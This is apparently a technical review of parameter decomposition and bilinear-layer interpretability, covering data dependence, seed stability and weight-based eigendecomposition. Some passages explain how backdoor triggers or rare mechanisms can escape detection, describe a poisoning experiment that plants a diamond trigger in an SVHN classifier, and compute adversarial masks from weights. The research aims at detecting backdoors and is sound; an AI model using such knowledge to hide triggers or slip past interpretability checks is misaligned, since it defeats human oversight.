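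To save computation, training carries r values over from one batch to the next. Each token position in each of the 64 passages has its own values, which remain when new text fills that position, and the adversary updates them three times per step. The researchers consider this efficient but unprincipled, because the decomposition might learn to keep the adversary stuck at weak values, so they evaluate with fresh values and more updates. The decomposition holds up reasonably well against 20 updates but not against 160.

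Sharing r across a batch also makes the test less sensitive to faults on rare inputs. If an ablation breaks the model on one passage in a batch of 128, that passage has less than 1 percent of the weight in the average, so the adversary will usually gain more from damaging the model on other passages. This may be acceptable for model editing. In an example from Bushnaq and colleagues, someone removes a model's knowledge of biology and wants its other behavior to stay the same. A few rare failures would matter little if the edited model behaved as expected on the vast majority of inputs. But those failures may be what matters for a safety argument.

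### How frequency of use sets the boundaries

A subcomponent can have rank one and still combine two unrelated jobs. If two pieces write to the same direction u, their sum is

u v_Aᵀ + u v_Bᵀ = u (v_A + v_B)ᵀ

which again has rank one. The importance loss gives no reason to separate them. Whenever the network needs either job, it needs the combined piece, which counts once, and splitting it can never reduce the count.

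Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in practice. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming activation pointed along their reading direction or against it. They also cite a theoretical construction that fits 64 circuits into layers of width 21, with only one circuit active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight, and the sum of each group has rank one. The importance loss alone would not push the method to use more than eight subcomponents.

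The frequency loss adds that incentive. If s_c is the sum of |g_c|^p over all tokens in the batch, where p is the exponent in the importance loss, then

frequency = (1/N) Σ_c s_c · log₂(1 + s_c)

where N is the number of tokens in the batch. When importance is either 0 or 1, s_c is simply the number of tokens that need the subcomponent. Because of the logarithm, one subcomponent with twice the use costs more than two subcomponents with the original use.

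The following sums are this reference's own and leave out the common factor 1/N. A subcomponent that 1,024 tokens need costs

1,024 × log₂(1,025) ≈ 10,241

Suppose it splits into two parts, and 512 tokens need the first part while a different 512 need the second. The cost falls to

2 × 512 × log₂(513) ≈ 9,219

If instead all 1,024 tokens need both parts, the cost rises to

2 × 1,024 × log₂(1,025) ≈ 20,483

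The weights are the same in both cases, but the split lowers the loss only in the first, because the data use the parts differently. When the tokens that use each part partly overlap, the loss is between those of the two cases. With two equally used parts, and with the importance loss included at its published weight, the split stops lowering the total loss once both are needed on about 80 of the 1,024 tokens.

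For instance, suppose one part of the matrix responds to French and the other to legal language, and both write to the same direction. The frequency loss is lower with two subcomponents if the data consists of French novels and English contracts, but lower with one if it consists of French contracts. Both decompositions are faithful to the matrix, since their subcomponents add up to the same weights.

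The effect also depends on batch size. If a batch rarely contains more than one token that needs either part, the logarithm is about 1 whether or not the parts are separate, so there is almost no pressure to split them. A batch in this experiment has 32,768 tokens.

Bushnaq and colleagues found the formula largely by trial and error, but they also give a reason for the logarithm. An error in a subcomponent's weights affects every token on which that subcomponent is used. Keeping the total error below a fixed limit therefore requires specifying frequently used subcomponents more precisely, and the number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of how often each is used. They say they are not confident that the formula is the best measure of simplicity.

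Use in the data also determines how subcomponents combine into larger parameter components, a step that the 2025 paper had left to future work. The 2026 procedure puts every subcomponent in its own group and then merges groups when this shortens the description of what the network uses. For two subcomponents with equal use, merging pays if

α < q / (1 − q) · log₂(k) / 2

where q is the fraction of one subcomponent's uses in which the network also needs the other, k is the number of groups, and α is the cost of each unit of rank. With 10,000 groups and an invented α of 10, the two belong together if q is above about 60 percent. The procedure counts only uses at the same token position, so it may fail to group the parts of an induction head, which can act at different positions. The researchers did not tune α carefully and rarely used these groups in their analyses, because they could usually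 interpret the subcomponents individually.

### The feature-splitting test

If the boundaries depend on use, more subcomponents might let the method divide the weights ever more finely. This would be feature splitting, which also occurs in sparse autoencoders and in transcoders, activation-based models that approximate a layer of the network with a dictionary of sparsely active features.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested for this by running their method with half, one, two and four times the main run's number of subcomponents, from about 19,000 to 156,000. The number of live subcomponents stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 in every run, and sparsity and reconstruction also stayed roughly constant. In transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 features, the number of live features grew almost in proportion to the dictionary.

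The lower count here is compatible with the 9,972 in the main decomposition because the two counts use different criteria. This test counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens, whereas the main decomposition used average importance. The researchers note that it's hard to choose a cutoff because subcomponents often have very small activations that mean little.

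Extra capacity goes unused because of the masks. If the method replaced a mechanism with many narrow copies, each important on only a few texts, the adversary could switch on copies that a text did not need. The output would then be too large and point in the wrong direction. Bushnaq and colleagues traced most of the 2025 method's spurious splitting at high importance coefficients to a technical detail that allowed masks to become negative.

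They also matched pieces across runs of different sizes. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57 percent of features had more than one close match in the larger one. Between the smallest and largest parameter decompositions, the figure was 2.7 percent. This matching is weaker evidence than the flat count, because subcomponents from different runs generally had low similarity, and a piece with no match also counts as unsplit.

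The flat count is good evidence that the number of subcomponents does not just follow the capacity the researchers provide. In the terms introduced earlier, the method is stable to dictionary size. The runs all used the same kind of text, so they cannot show whether it is also stable to a change of data. Even if the method returned the same 7,000 subcomponents at every capacity, it could return different ones on another corpus.

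### More use of activations in larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* argues that a decomposition needs activations to determine which of a matrix's many decompositions corresponds to the mechanisms the model uses, because the weights alone don't determine this.

The paper also reports that the adversarial method did poorly on larger models. In one test, a language model saw five text examples and had to pick the one that did not belong to a component. Guessing gives a score of 0.20. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2b, the adversarial method's components scored 0.20 and those from the paper's own method scored 0.62. The developers of a competing method produced these results, and they decomposed single matrices instead of whole models, so the results don't settle how well the adversarial method would scale.

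Their own method includes a loss that compares the matrix's output activations with their reconstruction. Adding this loss to the adversarial method made its components more interpretable and less redundant, though still worse than those from their method. Their method has no loss requiring the pieces to sum to the original weights, because such a requirement had mixed or negative effects in their tests. This is the only kind of loss in the adversarial method that needs no data.

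## Would the same weights be divided differently on other data?

Running the same method on the same network with two datasets could give results that differ in two ways. The method might miss components that the network never uses on one of the datasets, or it might divide the same weights into components differently. Missing some components does little harm as long as readers know which data the decomposition covers. But if the division depends on the data, it is harder to regard the components as the network's own mechanisms.

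### One matrix and three ways to split it

An invented network with two inputs shows how boundaries can move. Its only weight matrix is the 2×2 identity, which has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and returns every input unchanged. One way to split this matrix is along the axes:

axis pair: rows (1, 0), (0, 0) plus rows (0, 0), (0, 1)

One part copies the first number and the other copies the second. If every input in the decomposition data is either (a, 0) or (0, b), each input needs only one part, and ablating the other by any amount doesn't change the output.

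Now suppose that every input is (a, a) or (a, −a). With the axis pair, each of these inputs needs both parts. A different pair does better:

diagonal pair: rows (½, ½), (½, ½) plus rows (½, −½), (−½, ½)

One of these parts passes on the input's component along (1, 1), and the other passes on its component along (1, −1), so each input again needs only one part. The axis pair and the diagonal pair both consist of rank-one parts that sum exactly to the identity, so the weights alone don't determine which pair to choose. But the importance loss is lower for the axis pair on the first dataset and for the diagonal pair on the second.

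In a mixed dataset, the choice depends on the proportions. Let q be the share of inputs of the form (a, a), with the rest being (a, 0) or (0, b). The axis pair needs 1 + q parts per input on average, and the diagonal pair needs 2 − q. The axis pair therefore needs fewer parts than the diagonal pair when q is below 1/2, and more when q is above 1/2.

The parts don't have to be perpendicular, however, and a third pair suits this mixture better than the diagonal one:

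skewed pair: rows (1, 0), (1, 0) plus rows (0, 0), (−1, 1)

| Input | Axis pair | Diagonal pair | Skewed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, 0) | 1 part | 2 parts | 2 parts |
| (0, b) | 1 part | 2 parts | 1 part |
| (a, a) | 2 parts | 1 part | 1 part |
| Average, if (a, 0) and (0, b) are equally common | 1 + q | 2 − q | 1.5 − q/2 |

The skewed pair uses fewer parts on average than the diagonal pair for every q below 1, and fewer than the axis pair once q exceeds 1/3. With two parts, only two of the three kinds of input can use one part each, so the average is lowest when the remaining kind is the rarest. The best split therefore changes once (a, a) is no longer the rarest input. The frequency loss in the 2026 method could shift the exact value of q at which this happens, but that loss also depends on the data.

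The choice of pair changes what an edit to the network does. With the axis pair, deleting the part that copies the first number turns (a, a) into (0, a). With the diagonal pair, deleting the (1, 1) part turns (a, a) into (0, 0) and (a, 0) into (a/2, −a/2). An analyst who found the diagonal pair on diagonal data would think the deletion affects only inputs like (a, a), but it also changes every input with a single nonzero number.

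The same argument works for any invertible matrix W, not just the identity. Multiplying every part on the left by W gives three ways to split W, with the same counts as in the table. For the matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), one diagonal part has rows (5, 5) and (0.5, 0.5), and the other has rows (5, −5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The singular value decomposition of that matrix gives the axis pair on any data, because it depends only on the weights.

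If both numbers vary independently, nearly every input needs both parts of any pair, so the data give no reason to prefer one pair over another. Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar case in 2025 in the output matrix that their method split into 50 subcomponents. They write that such subcomponents "need not align with any particular basis". They consider this unimportant because the subcomponents are always active together and belong to one larger component. On that reading, the identity matrix is one component of rank two when both numbers vary independently, but two components when only one number is nonzero at a time.

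### What the rest of the network contributes

In the identity example, nothing after the matrix distinguishes one direction from another. Most networks apply a nonlinear operation next, and this can favor a particular split.

Suppose the invented network sets negative outputs to zero with a ReLU, and its inputs are spread evenly over all directions. The part that copies a number is unnecessary whenever that number is negative, because the output is zero with or without it. A quarter of inputs have two positive numbers and require both parts of the axis pair, half require one part, and a quarter require none. The average is 1 part per input, compared with 1.75 for the diagonal pair on the same inputs. Without the ReLU, this data would give no reason to prefer either pair.

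Data can still override this preference. If half the inputs are (a, a) and half are (a, −a), where a is always positive, the axis pair needs 1.5 parts on average and the diagonal pair needs 1.

A language model has many nonlinear operations, and training fits its weights to regularities in the training data. Many boundaries between components may therefore stay the same if the data changes moderately. The example shows only that the losses don't guarantee this.

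### Mechanisms that the data never use

The reconstruction losses don't constrain weights that read only from directions absent from the decomposition data, so these weights could end up in several places. They might stay in the remainder, though the 2026 method penalizes the remainder's size, which pushes them into the subcomponents. They could go into some, perhaps many, of the 28,940 subcomponents (out of 38,912) that fell below the threshold for being alive. They could also become part of a live subcomponent that does something unrelated. If a subcomponent uvᵀ reads from a common direction v, and t is a direction absent from the data, then u(v + t)ᵀ still has rank one and differs from uvᵀ only on inputs that contain t, so the two behave identically on the whole dataset.

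A mechanism can also go unused when all the directions it reads from are common. Take a neuron that computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

where x₁ and x₂ are 1 when a certain word is present and 0 when it is absent. The neuron produces a nonzero output only when both words occur. If each word is common in the data but they never occur together, the neuron's output is always zero. One can ablate either incoming weight, or both, without changing anything. A backdoor trigger made of ordinary words could work like this, so a dataset that covers the model's whole vocabulary might still never activate it.

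A similar problem affects rare mechanisms. A subcomponent that is fully necessary on only one token in ten million has an average importance of 0.0000001. That is below the threshold of one in a million that Bushnaq and colleagues used in 2026, so the subcomponent counts as dead, even though it would have been necessary on about 1,300 of the tokens used for the decomposition.

The losses also barely penalize leaving out such a mechanism. Suppose leaving it out adds 5 to the KL divergence on the one token that depends on it, which would be a serious error. The average over all tokens would rise by only 0.0000005, compared with a stochastic reconstruction loss of 0.24 at the end of training.

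The threshold isn't entirely arbitrary. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend looking at each subcomponent's average importance over a batch, where they typically find a sharp drop between the live and the dead ones. But a batch of 32,768 tokens has only about a 1 in 300 chance of containing a token that needs the subcomponent in this example. The drop separates subcomponents the model uses regularly from those it uses rarely or never, so a backdoor would probably be counted as dead.

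### Decomposing on part of the data

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using this dependence by decomposing a network on only a subset of its data. They acknowledge that this would not find all of the model's subcomponents, but it might require much less compute and be more practical for a narrow investigation or an edit.

The suggestion is most attractive if the smaller decomposition's subcomponents are a subset of the larger one's. Decomposing a model on legal contracts would then produce the same subcomponents that are important for contracts in a decomposition on all text, and several narrow decompositions could be combined into a broad one.

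The identity example shows how this can fail. Suppose 90 percent of all inputs are (a, 0) or (0, b), in equal numbers, and the other 10 percent are (a, a) or (a, −a). On the full dataset, the axis pair is better because it uses only 1.1 parts per input on average. A decomposition on only the diagonal inputs would return the diagonal pair, neither of which is in the full decomposition. Both decompositions describe the matrix correctly, but one cannot assemble the full decomposition by collecting parts from decompositions on narrower data.

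The narrow decomposition would still be useful because it gives the shorter account of the diagonal inputs, which may be all that someone studying those inputs wants. But its parts may not be the natural units for the rest of the data.

### How much two runs differ on the same data

Bushnaq and colleagues tested how much decompositions vary on the same data by running theirs with five random seeds and changing nothing else. They matched each subcomponent in one run to the most similar one in another, then averaged the cosine similarities of these matches. An average of 1 would mean every subcomponent had an identical counterpart.

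| What the comparison covers | Similarity after training | Similarity at random initialization |
|---|---|---|
| Directions written to (u) | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Directions read from (v) | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole subcomponents (uvᵀ) | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The runs agree far more than they would by chance, but a typical subcomponent has no close counterpart in another run. Grouping subcomponents into larger components raised the similarity only to 0.32. To show an effect of data, a change of corpus would have to lower the already low similarity between seeds. If decompositions on two different corpora had an average similarity of 0.28, changing the corpus would have made no measurable difference beyond that of changing the seed.

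The directions of transcoders trained to reproduce the network's final output, the closest comparison, had similarities of 0.35 to 0.44. For transcoders trained in the usual way, to reconstruct activations at each layer, the similarities were 0.61 to 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these numbers. They consider agreement between seeds desirable but think faithfulness to the network's mechanisms is probably more important. They also say a network might have a space of equally good decompositions instead of one correct set of mechanisms.

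Low similarity can also exaggerate how much two runs disagree. If one run splits the identity matrix into the axis pair and another into the diagonal pair, the best matches between whole parts have a similarity of only 0.5, although each pair adds up to the same matrix. Two arbitrary splits of a higher-rank component can be even less similar. Grouping should remove this effect if it puts the right subcomponents together. It raised the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32, which suggests that arbitrary splits aren't the main cause of the low similarity. However, the grouping was only roughly tuned and may have missed some of the larger components.

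The seed comparison makes it hard to call the individual subcomponents *the* mechanisms of this network. All five runs could still be faithful to what the network does, so the comparison doesn't show that their accounts of it conflict.

### How to test a change of data

None of the experiments described so far varies the decomposition data while keeping the network and method fixed. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed a two-layer model trained on SimpleStories and found its components cleaner than those of the Pile model. But the network was different too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. GPT-2 small has been decomposed on two sentences and on OpenWebText, but with different methods.

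A suitable experiment would decompose one language model on two corpora, such as prose and computer code, with several seeds for each and the same settings and number of tokens throughout. It would then test whether runs on different corpora are less similar than runs on the same corpus. It should repeat the test with only the subcomponents that are important on both corpora, because otherwise low similarity could just mean that code uses parts of the model that prose doesn't.

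Geometric similarity has the weaknesses just described, so the experiment should also measure how well a decomposition transfers to other data. One could freeze the subcomponents found on prose, train a new causal importance function for them on code, and count how many subcomponents each token needs to reach a given reconstruction loss. If the count is about the same as for subcomponents found on code, the division found on prose carries over to code well enough for practical purposes. In the identity example, the axis pair would need two subcomponents on every diagonal input, while the diagonal pair would need one.

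A much cheaper version could use the toy network that stores five features as a pentagon. One would leave its weights alone and decompose it on inputs where the first two features always occur together at equal strength. If w₁ and w₂ are the first two columns of the embedding matrix, their contribution to the layer is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)

The last term is zero on all of these inputs, so one subcomponent that writes to w₁ + w₂ should replace the two found in the earlier experiments. The difference between the columns would become an unused part of the weights. If the method still returned five separate columns, the cause would have to be something other than the losses.

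### The case for defining mechanisms by use

There is still a case for making a decomposition depend on data. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue, possibly with weights scattered over several layers. They argue that a single vector in parameter space implements this knowledge. We can identify the vector by when the network uses it. Changing the weights along it alters the output on inputs that draw on the fact, while ablating it on other inputs leaves the output unchanged. Without inputs, there would be no reason to group those scattered weights.

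The identity matrix supports the same view, because the matrix alone doesn't determine whether its real parts are the axis pair or the diagonal pair. An analyst who doesn't consider inputs must either leave the matrix whole or split it by convention. The training distribution is also a natural choice of inputs, since it shaped the weights. A decomposition relative to that distribution is the right one for someone who wants to know how a model does what it was trained to do.

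An analyst who suspects a particular trigger can also add examples of it to the decomposition data, and they need not be common. Suppose the trigger's mechanism is necessary on one token in each 512-token passage where the trigger occurs. The mechanism passes the threshold of one in a million if more than about one passage in 1,950 contains the trigger, or roughly one passage every 30 batches at the published batch size. Such a small addition would hardly affect the boundaries between common components. Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee a clean component, but training would at least include examples of the mechanism in use. This only works if the analyst already suspects the trigger, as with the sparse autoencoders that needed chat data to represent refusal.

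An analyst can also measure what the method leaves out, because the subcomponents and the remainder add up exactly to the original weights. In the 2026 decomposition, the mean squared value of the remainder's entries was 0.0000024, a root mean square of about 0.0015 per weight. Deleting the remainder while keeping every subcomponent at full strength raised the model's loss on held-out text only from 2.71 to 2.72. Activation-based methods also leave an error, but it is a difference between activations and exists only for inputs that someone has run.

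A matrix with a small remainder can still contain unused weights, because the penalty on the remainder's size moves them into dead subcomponents. An analyst looking for unused mechanisms should therefore examine the sum of the remainder and the dead subcomponents. This can narrow the search considerably, but it would still miss unused weights in live subcomponents, which cannot be distinguished from the used weights there using the decomposition data.

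## What can be computed from a bilinear layer's weights alone?

Parameter decomposition needs data because a weight matrix can be split exactly into parts in many ways, and the method chooses one based on how the network behaves on inputs. Work on bilinear layers avoids the need for data by changing the network's architecture. Each output of a bilinear layer is a quadratic function of the input, and standard linear algebra can split that function into parts using only the layer's weights.

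Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, worked out the algebra that makes this possible. Pearce and colleagues (2024) combined it with an eigendecomposition to interpret trained networks.

### From the weights to an interaction matrix

A bilinear layer has two weight matrices, W and V, which both read the input x. It multiplies their results entry by entry, an operation written ⊙:

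g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

A third matrix P turns these products into the layer's output. If w_a and v_a are the a-th rows of W and V, then the a-th product is

g_a(x) = (w_a·x)(v_a·x) = Σ_i Σ_j w_ai v_aj x_i x_j

This is a weighted sum over pairs of input numbers. The weights b_aij = w_ai v_aj form a three-dimensional array, or third-order tensor. This tensor and P together determine everything the layer computes.

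An analyst usually wants to explain one output at a time, such as a classifier's score for the digit 3. Let u be the output direction for that score. The output along u is a weighted sum of the products g_a, with weights c = Pᵀu, so

output along u = Σ_a c_a (w_a·x)(v_a·x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σ_a c_a w_a v_aᵀ

Q is the interaction matrix for the direction u, and its entry Q_ij is the weight on the product x_i x_j. Since x_i x_j equals x_j x_i, only the sum Q_ij + Q_ji affects the output. Replacing both entries with their average therefore makes the matrix symmetric, and the discarded part, ½(Q − Qᵀ), contributes zero for every x.

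The symmetric Q also stays the same when the weights change but the function doesn't, as when we double a row of W and halve the same row of V, or exchange W and V. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use a general theorem about polynomials to show that two bilinear layers compute the same function if and only if their symmetric tensors are equal.

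Every symmetric matrix has an eigendecomposition, which gives

xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

The eigenvectors e are perpendicular unit vectors, and the eigenvalues λ are real numbers that can be positive or negative. Each eigenvector contributes separately, with no cross terms. Keeping the k eigenvalues of largest magnitude gives the best rank-k approximation to Q, but that alone doesn't show that these directions matter most on real inputs.

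### The example x₁x₂

Take an invented layer with two inputs and one product, where w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Its output is x₁x₂, and its symmetric interaction matrix has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). The eigenvalues are +½, for the direction (1, 1)/√2, and −½, for the direction (1, −1)/√2. The decomposition is therefore

x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4

For the input (3, 5), this gives (64 − 4)/4 = 15. Deriving the decomposition uses only the weights, and the result holds for every input as long as we keep both terms.

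A layer with two products could compute the same function by squaring (x₁ + x₂)/2 and subtracting the square of (x₁ − x₂)/2. Its weight matrices would be different, but its interaction matrix would be the same.

The eigenvectors are not necessarily the most natural description. If x₁ and x₂ each equal 1 when some feature is present and 0 otherwise, the layer computes a logical AND, which neither eigenvector shows by itself. On the input (1, 0), the two eigenvectors contribute +¼ and −¼, which cancel to give an output of 0. An analyst who kept only the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue would predict ¼.

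The split also depends on how the network scales its intermediate values. Suppose an earlier layer doubles x₁ and the bilinear layer halves its weight on that number to compensate. The network still computes x₁x₂, but the eigendecomposition becomes

x₁x₂ = ((2x₁ + x₂)² − (2x₁ − x₂)²)/8

Both formulas are exact. They differ because eigenvectors have to be perpendicular, and rescaling an axis changes which directions are perpendicular. So the method chooses directions using a convention about how to scale the axes, rather than using data. Sharkey had already said that any choice of directions here would be somewhat arbitrary, because linear maps have no preferred basis, and suggested that the data distribution might help in choosing one.

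### Why an elementwise nonlinearity blocks the rewriting

A gated layer is similar to a bilinear one, but it applies a nonlinear function σ to each element of Vx, so it computes (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx). If σ is a ReLU, the layer in the example computes x₁·ReLU(x₂), which equals 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at (−1, −1). No interaction matrix Q can reproduce this function, because xᵀQx always has the same value at x and −x, where the two minus signs cancel.

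One matrix describes the function where x₂ is positive, and a matrix of zeros describes it where x₂ is negative. A layer with hundreds of gated units can divide the input space into an enormous number of such regions, and you need to know something about the inputs to tell which regions matter. With a smooth nonlinearity, generally no matrix describes the function exactly, even within a region.

Sharkey makes a similar argument about ordinary layers, which compute σ(Wx). One can write the output as m(x) ⊙ Wx, where m(x) is a vector of multipliers (ones and zeros for a ReLU). In general, the only way to find the multipliers is to run the input through the layer. In a bilinear layer, they are Vx, a linear function that one can read from the weights.

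The method doesn't apply to most existing models. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) reports that deployed language models still use gated layers by default, and that getting a bilinear layer requires training from scratch. Pearce and colleagues got bilinear layers with less compute by converting TinyLlama, an existing language model with 1.1 billion parameters. They gradually removed the nonlinearity over 120 million tokens of fine-tuning, then trained on another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a copy they fine-tuned without the change. But conversion changes the weights, so an analysis of the converted model is not strictly an analysis of the original.

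### Handwritten digits and clothing

The clearest results come from small image classifiers that Pearce and colleagues trained on MNIST (small grayscale images of handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (similar images of clothing). An embedding matrix E maps the pixels p to the bilinear layer's input, and a final matrix maps the layer's output to one score per class. The output direction u for a class is that class's row of the final matrix.

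Because the embedding is linear, one can carry an eigenvector back to the pixels without any approximation:

e·(Ep) = (Eᵀe)·p

The vector Eᵀe has one number per pixel, so one can display it as an image, called a template. Each class score is a weighted sum of the squared dot products between the input image and a fixed set of templates. For a network without biases, this is the complete formula from pixels to scores.

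Many of the top templates are easy to recognize. For the digit 5, the two most important positive templates match the horizontal stroke at the top, at slightly different positions, and the next two match the bottom part. The negative templates are less intuitive, but they tend to match features that count against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right where the stroke should be.

The Fashion-MNIST templates mostly pick out edges, such as the gap between trouser legs, because of the squaring. A template with positive values on one side of an edge and negative values on the other gives a large result when only one side is bright, whichever it is. When both are bright, the two parts cancel.

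The same property makes single templates easy to misread. In their earlier workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues ran images through the network to see which ones activated each eigenvector most. The three images that most activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so it probably cancels this effect. A badly drawn 5 got about equal positive contributions for 5, 6 and 8, and the network classified it correctly only because the negative eigenvectors reduced the score for 5 least.

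Only a few of the eigenvectors are needed for accurate classification. In the workshop paper, the networks had an internal dimension of 300, and keeping only 10 eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent. The later paper reports an accuracy drop of 0.01 percent with only a handful. The researchers chose which eigenvectors to keep using only the eigenvalues, but they needed labeled images to measure the drop in accuracy.

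Separately trained networks also had similar top eigenvectors for the same digit, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 across training runs. The similarity was generally higher for larger networks. In the workshop paper, even the templates of a network of dimension 30 had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.6 to those of a network of dimension 300.

These numbers aren't comparable with the 0.28 for parameter decompositions from different seeds, because those decompositions were all of the same network. Repeating an eigendecomposition on the same network always gives the same result, apart from arbitrary signs and ties between eigenvalues. The similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 is evidence that training on MNIST leads to similar solutions, so the readable templates are less likely to be accidents of a single run.

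### What noise in training does to the templates

The templates are easier to read when the network is trained on noisy images. Without noise, many have large values at the edge of the image, where digits almost never appear. Pearce and colleagues suspect that the network has overfitted to a few unusual images. The weights on a pixel that is dark in nearly every training image have little effect on the training loss, so they can take odd values. Noise makes every pixel vary, so odd weights at the edge add random errors to the scores.

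In the workshop paper, adding noise to the inputs of each layer removed the edge values and raised accuracy from 98.05 to 98.34 percent. Weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, made the templates cleaner still but returned accuracy to its original level. Dropout, another common way to reduce overfitting, had little effect on the templates. The October paper is inconsistent about how noise affects the number of important eigenvectors. Its main text reports a lower-rank spectrum with more noise, but an appendix reports that noise increases the number and weight decay reduces it.

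The readable pictures are therefore partly a result of how the researchers trained the networks. The unreadable ones may be more useful as evidence, because they make the odd weights at the edges easy to see. Ordinary test digits are dark there, so running the network on them would hardly reveal those weights.

### Recovering a hidden labeling rule

One experiment had a known answer. In 2023, Stephen Casper released a network he had trained on MNIST images with secret yes-or-no labels and challenged others to find the labeling rule. He gave several hints, including that the rule was simple, and supplied an image of a 1.

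In *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) worked out the rule the network uses to classify images. They ran the dataset through the network and plotted the activations of a layer with 200 neurons, which formed a V shape. They then generated images that strongly activated particular neurons. Some looked like a 1 and others like its photographic negative. When they added the hint image to the plot, it landed at the far end of one arm of the V, and its negative matched the other arm. The network outputs yes if an image is close enough to the hint image or its negative. Their version of this rule agreed with the network on 96.2 percent of images, and Casper confirmed the solution.

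Pearce and colleagues could not apply their method to Casper's network because it was not bilinear, so they trained a bilinear network on the same task. They then analyzed its weights without using the dataset or the hint. They took the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores as the output direction and found one large positive eigenvalue, with the others close to zero. The matching template was the target image, positive where the 1 is bright and negative around it.

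The comparison flatters the method somewhat. Pearce and colleagues knew the answer when they looked, and the rule suits a bilinear layer unusually well. Let s be the overlap between an image and the hint image after subtracting ½ from each of the hint's pixels. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's rule says no when s is between −17,305 and −7,762, and yes otherwise. Completing the square turns this into

yes if (s + 12,533.5)² > 4,771.5²

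This is a squared overlap with one template, plus constants. A bilinear layer can represent the constants if it has biases, which are equivalent to an extra input that always equals 1. Pearce and colleagues found that biases helped a great deal on this task. One should expect a single large eigenvalue here, and a rule without this quadratic form might have produced a much less tidy spectrum.

Even so, the weights-only step was informative, because the eigendecomposition could have returned many eigenvalues of similar size or an unrecognizable template. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to reflect quirks of the training images, and they disappeared when the researchers regularized the network more strongly.

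### Adversarial masks without forward passes

Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to attack the MNIST classifier with adversarial masks. An adversarial mask is a fixed pattern added to any image to push the classifier towards a chosen wrong digit. Researchers normally find such patterns by running the network many times and adjusting the pattern, but Pearce and colleagues calculated them from the weights.

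The mask should have an overlap of 1 with the chosen template and 0 with the others. Adding the template for the digit 3 itself would also raise the scores of other digits, because their templates overlap with it. For two invented templates, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the mask for the first is (1, −0.75), since 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. Pearce and colleagues used a matrix pseudoinverse to do the same for the top 10 positive eigenvectors. The resulting masks don't look like digits, although the templates do.

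Adding the mask at strength r changes the chosen eigenvector's contribution from λ(e·x)² to λ(e·x + r)² and leaves the other nine contributions unchanged. The mask's effect on the scores for any given image can therefore be computed from the weights. How often the attack succeeds can't be computed from the weights alone, because it also depends on the scores that real images start with. In tests on digit images, the masks reduced accuracy considerably more than random rearrangements of the same masks did, even on a network trained with noise.

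Another attack used a mask that exploited the unusual edge weights of a network trained without noise. The researchers restricted the mask to pixels at the outer edge that are active in fewer than 1 percent of samples. Choosing those pixels requires the dataset, so the full mask cannot be computed from the weights alone, although the pattern inside it can.

### Finding a backdoor by comparing weights

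Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used symmetric tensors to compare networks rather than decompose one. Their similarity score is 1 only if one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's on every input. Scores below 1 depend on how much weight each input gets. They weight inputs by a Gaussian distribution in which every pixel varies independently and by the same amount, which lets them calculate the score exactly from a formula, without sampling images. The score is computed from the weights alone, but its size depends on an assumption about inputs that photographs don't satisfy.

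They tested it on a bilinear classifier for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. In a later phase of training, 10 percent of the images had a small black diamond in the upper right corner and the label 9. This created a backdoor that worked on 96 percent of attempts, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81 percent. They then measured how sharply each similarity score separated versions of the network saved before the poisoning from those saved after it.

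| What the score compares | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Symmetric tensors | 0.24 |
| Symmetric tensors, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Images with the diamond gave the clearest signal, but only someone who already knows the trigger can make them. The tensor comparison also pointed to the right digit without needing the trigger, but it required a clean version of the network, and the experiment did not go on to reconstruct the diamond. A change in the score for 9 also does not show that anything is wrong, because in another of the paper's experiments, adding ordinary 9s to the training data sharply changed the function for that digit too.

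### Why image classifiers are the most favorable case

In these classifiers, each row of the last matrix is an output direction for a known digit. Pearce and colleagues also found output directions without class labels, by taking a singular value decomposition of the whole tensor. The most important direction roughly separated digits with a strong vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from those with a strong horizontal one, mainly 5. Describing the direction this way still required knowing which output stood for which digit. The outputs of a layer inside a language model have no such labels, so they used sparse autoencoders there.

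The templates are also pictures, so people can interpret them by looking. The eigendecomposition supplies the numbers in each template, but people recognize one as the top stroke of a 5 because they have seen many 5s. A list of 784 equally exact numbers describing something that can't be seen would be much harder to understand.

Most of these networks also have only one bilinear layer. With two, the output is a polynomial of degree four, which a single interaction matrix can't describe. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues worked backwards, treating each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction for the first. With a dimension of 300, this gives up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors for each digit, and every additional layer multiplies the number by 300. The analysis was manageable for their two-layer MNIST network because each digit typically had only one prominent positive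 and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer.

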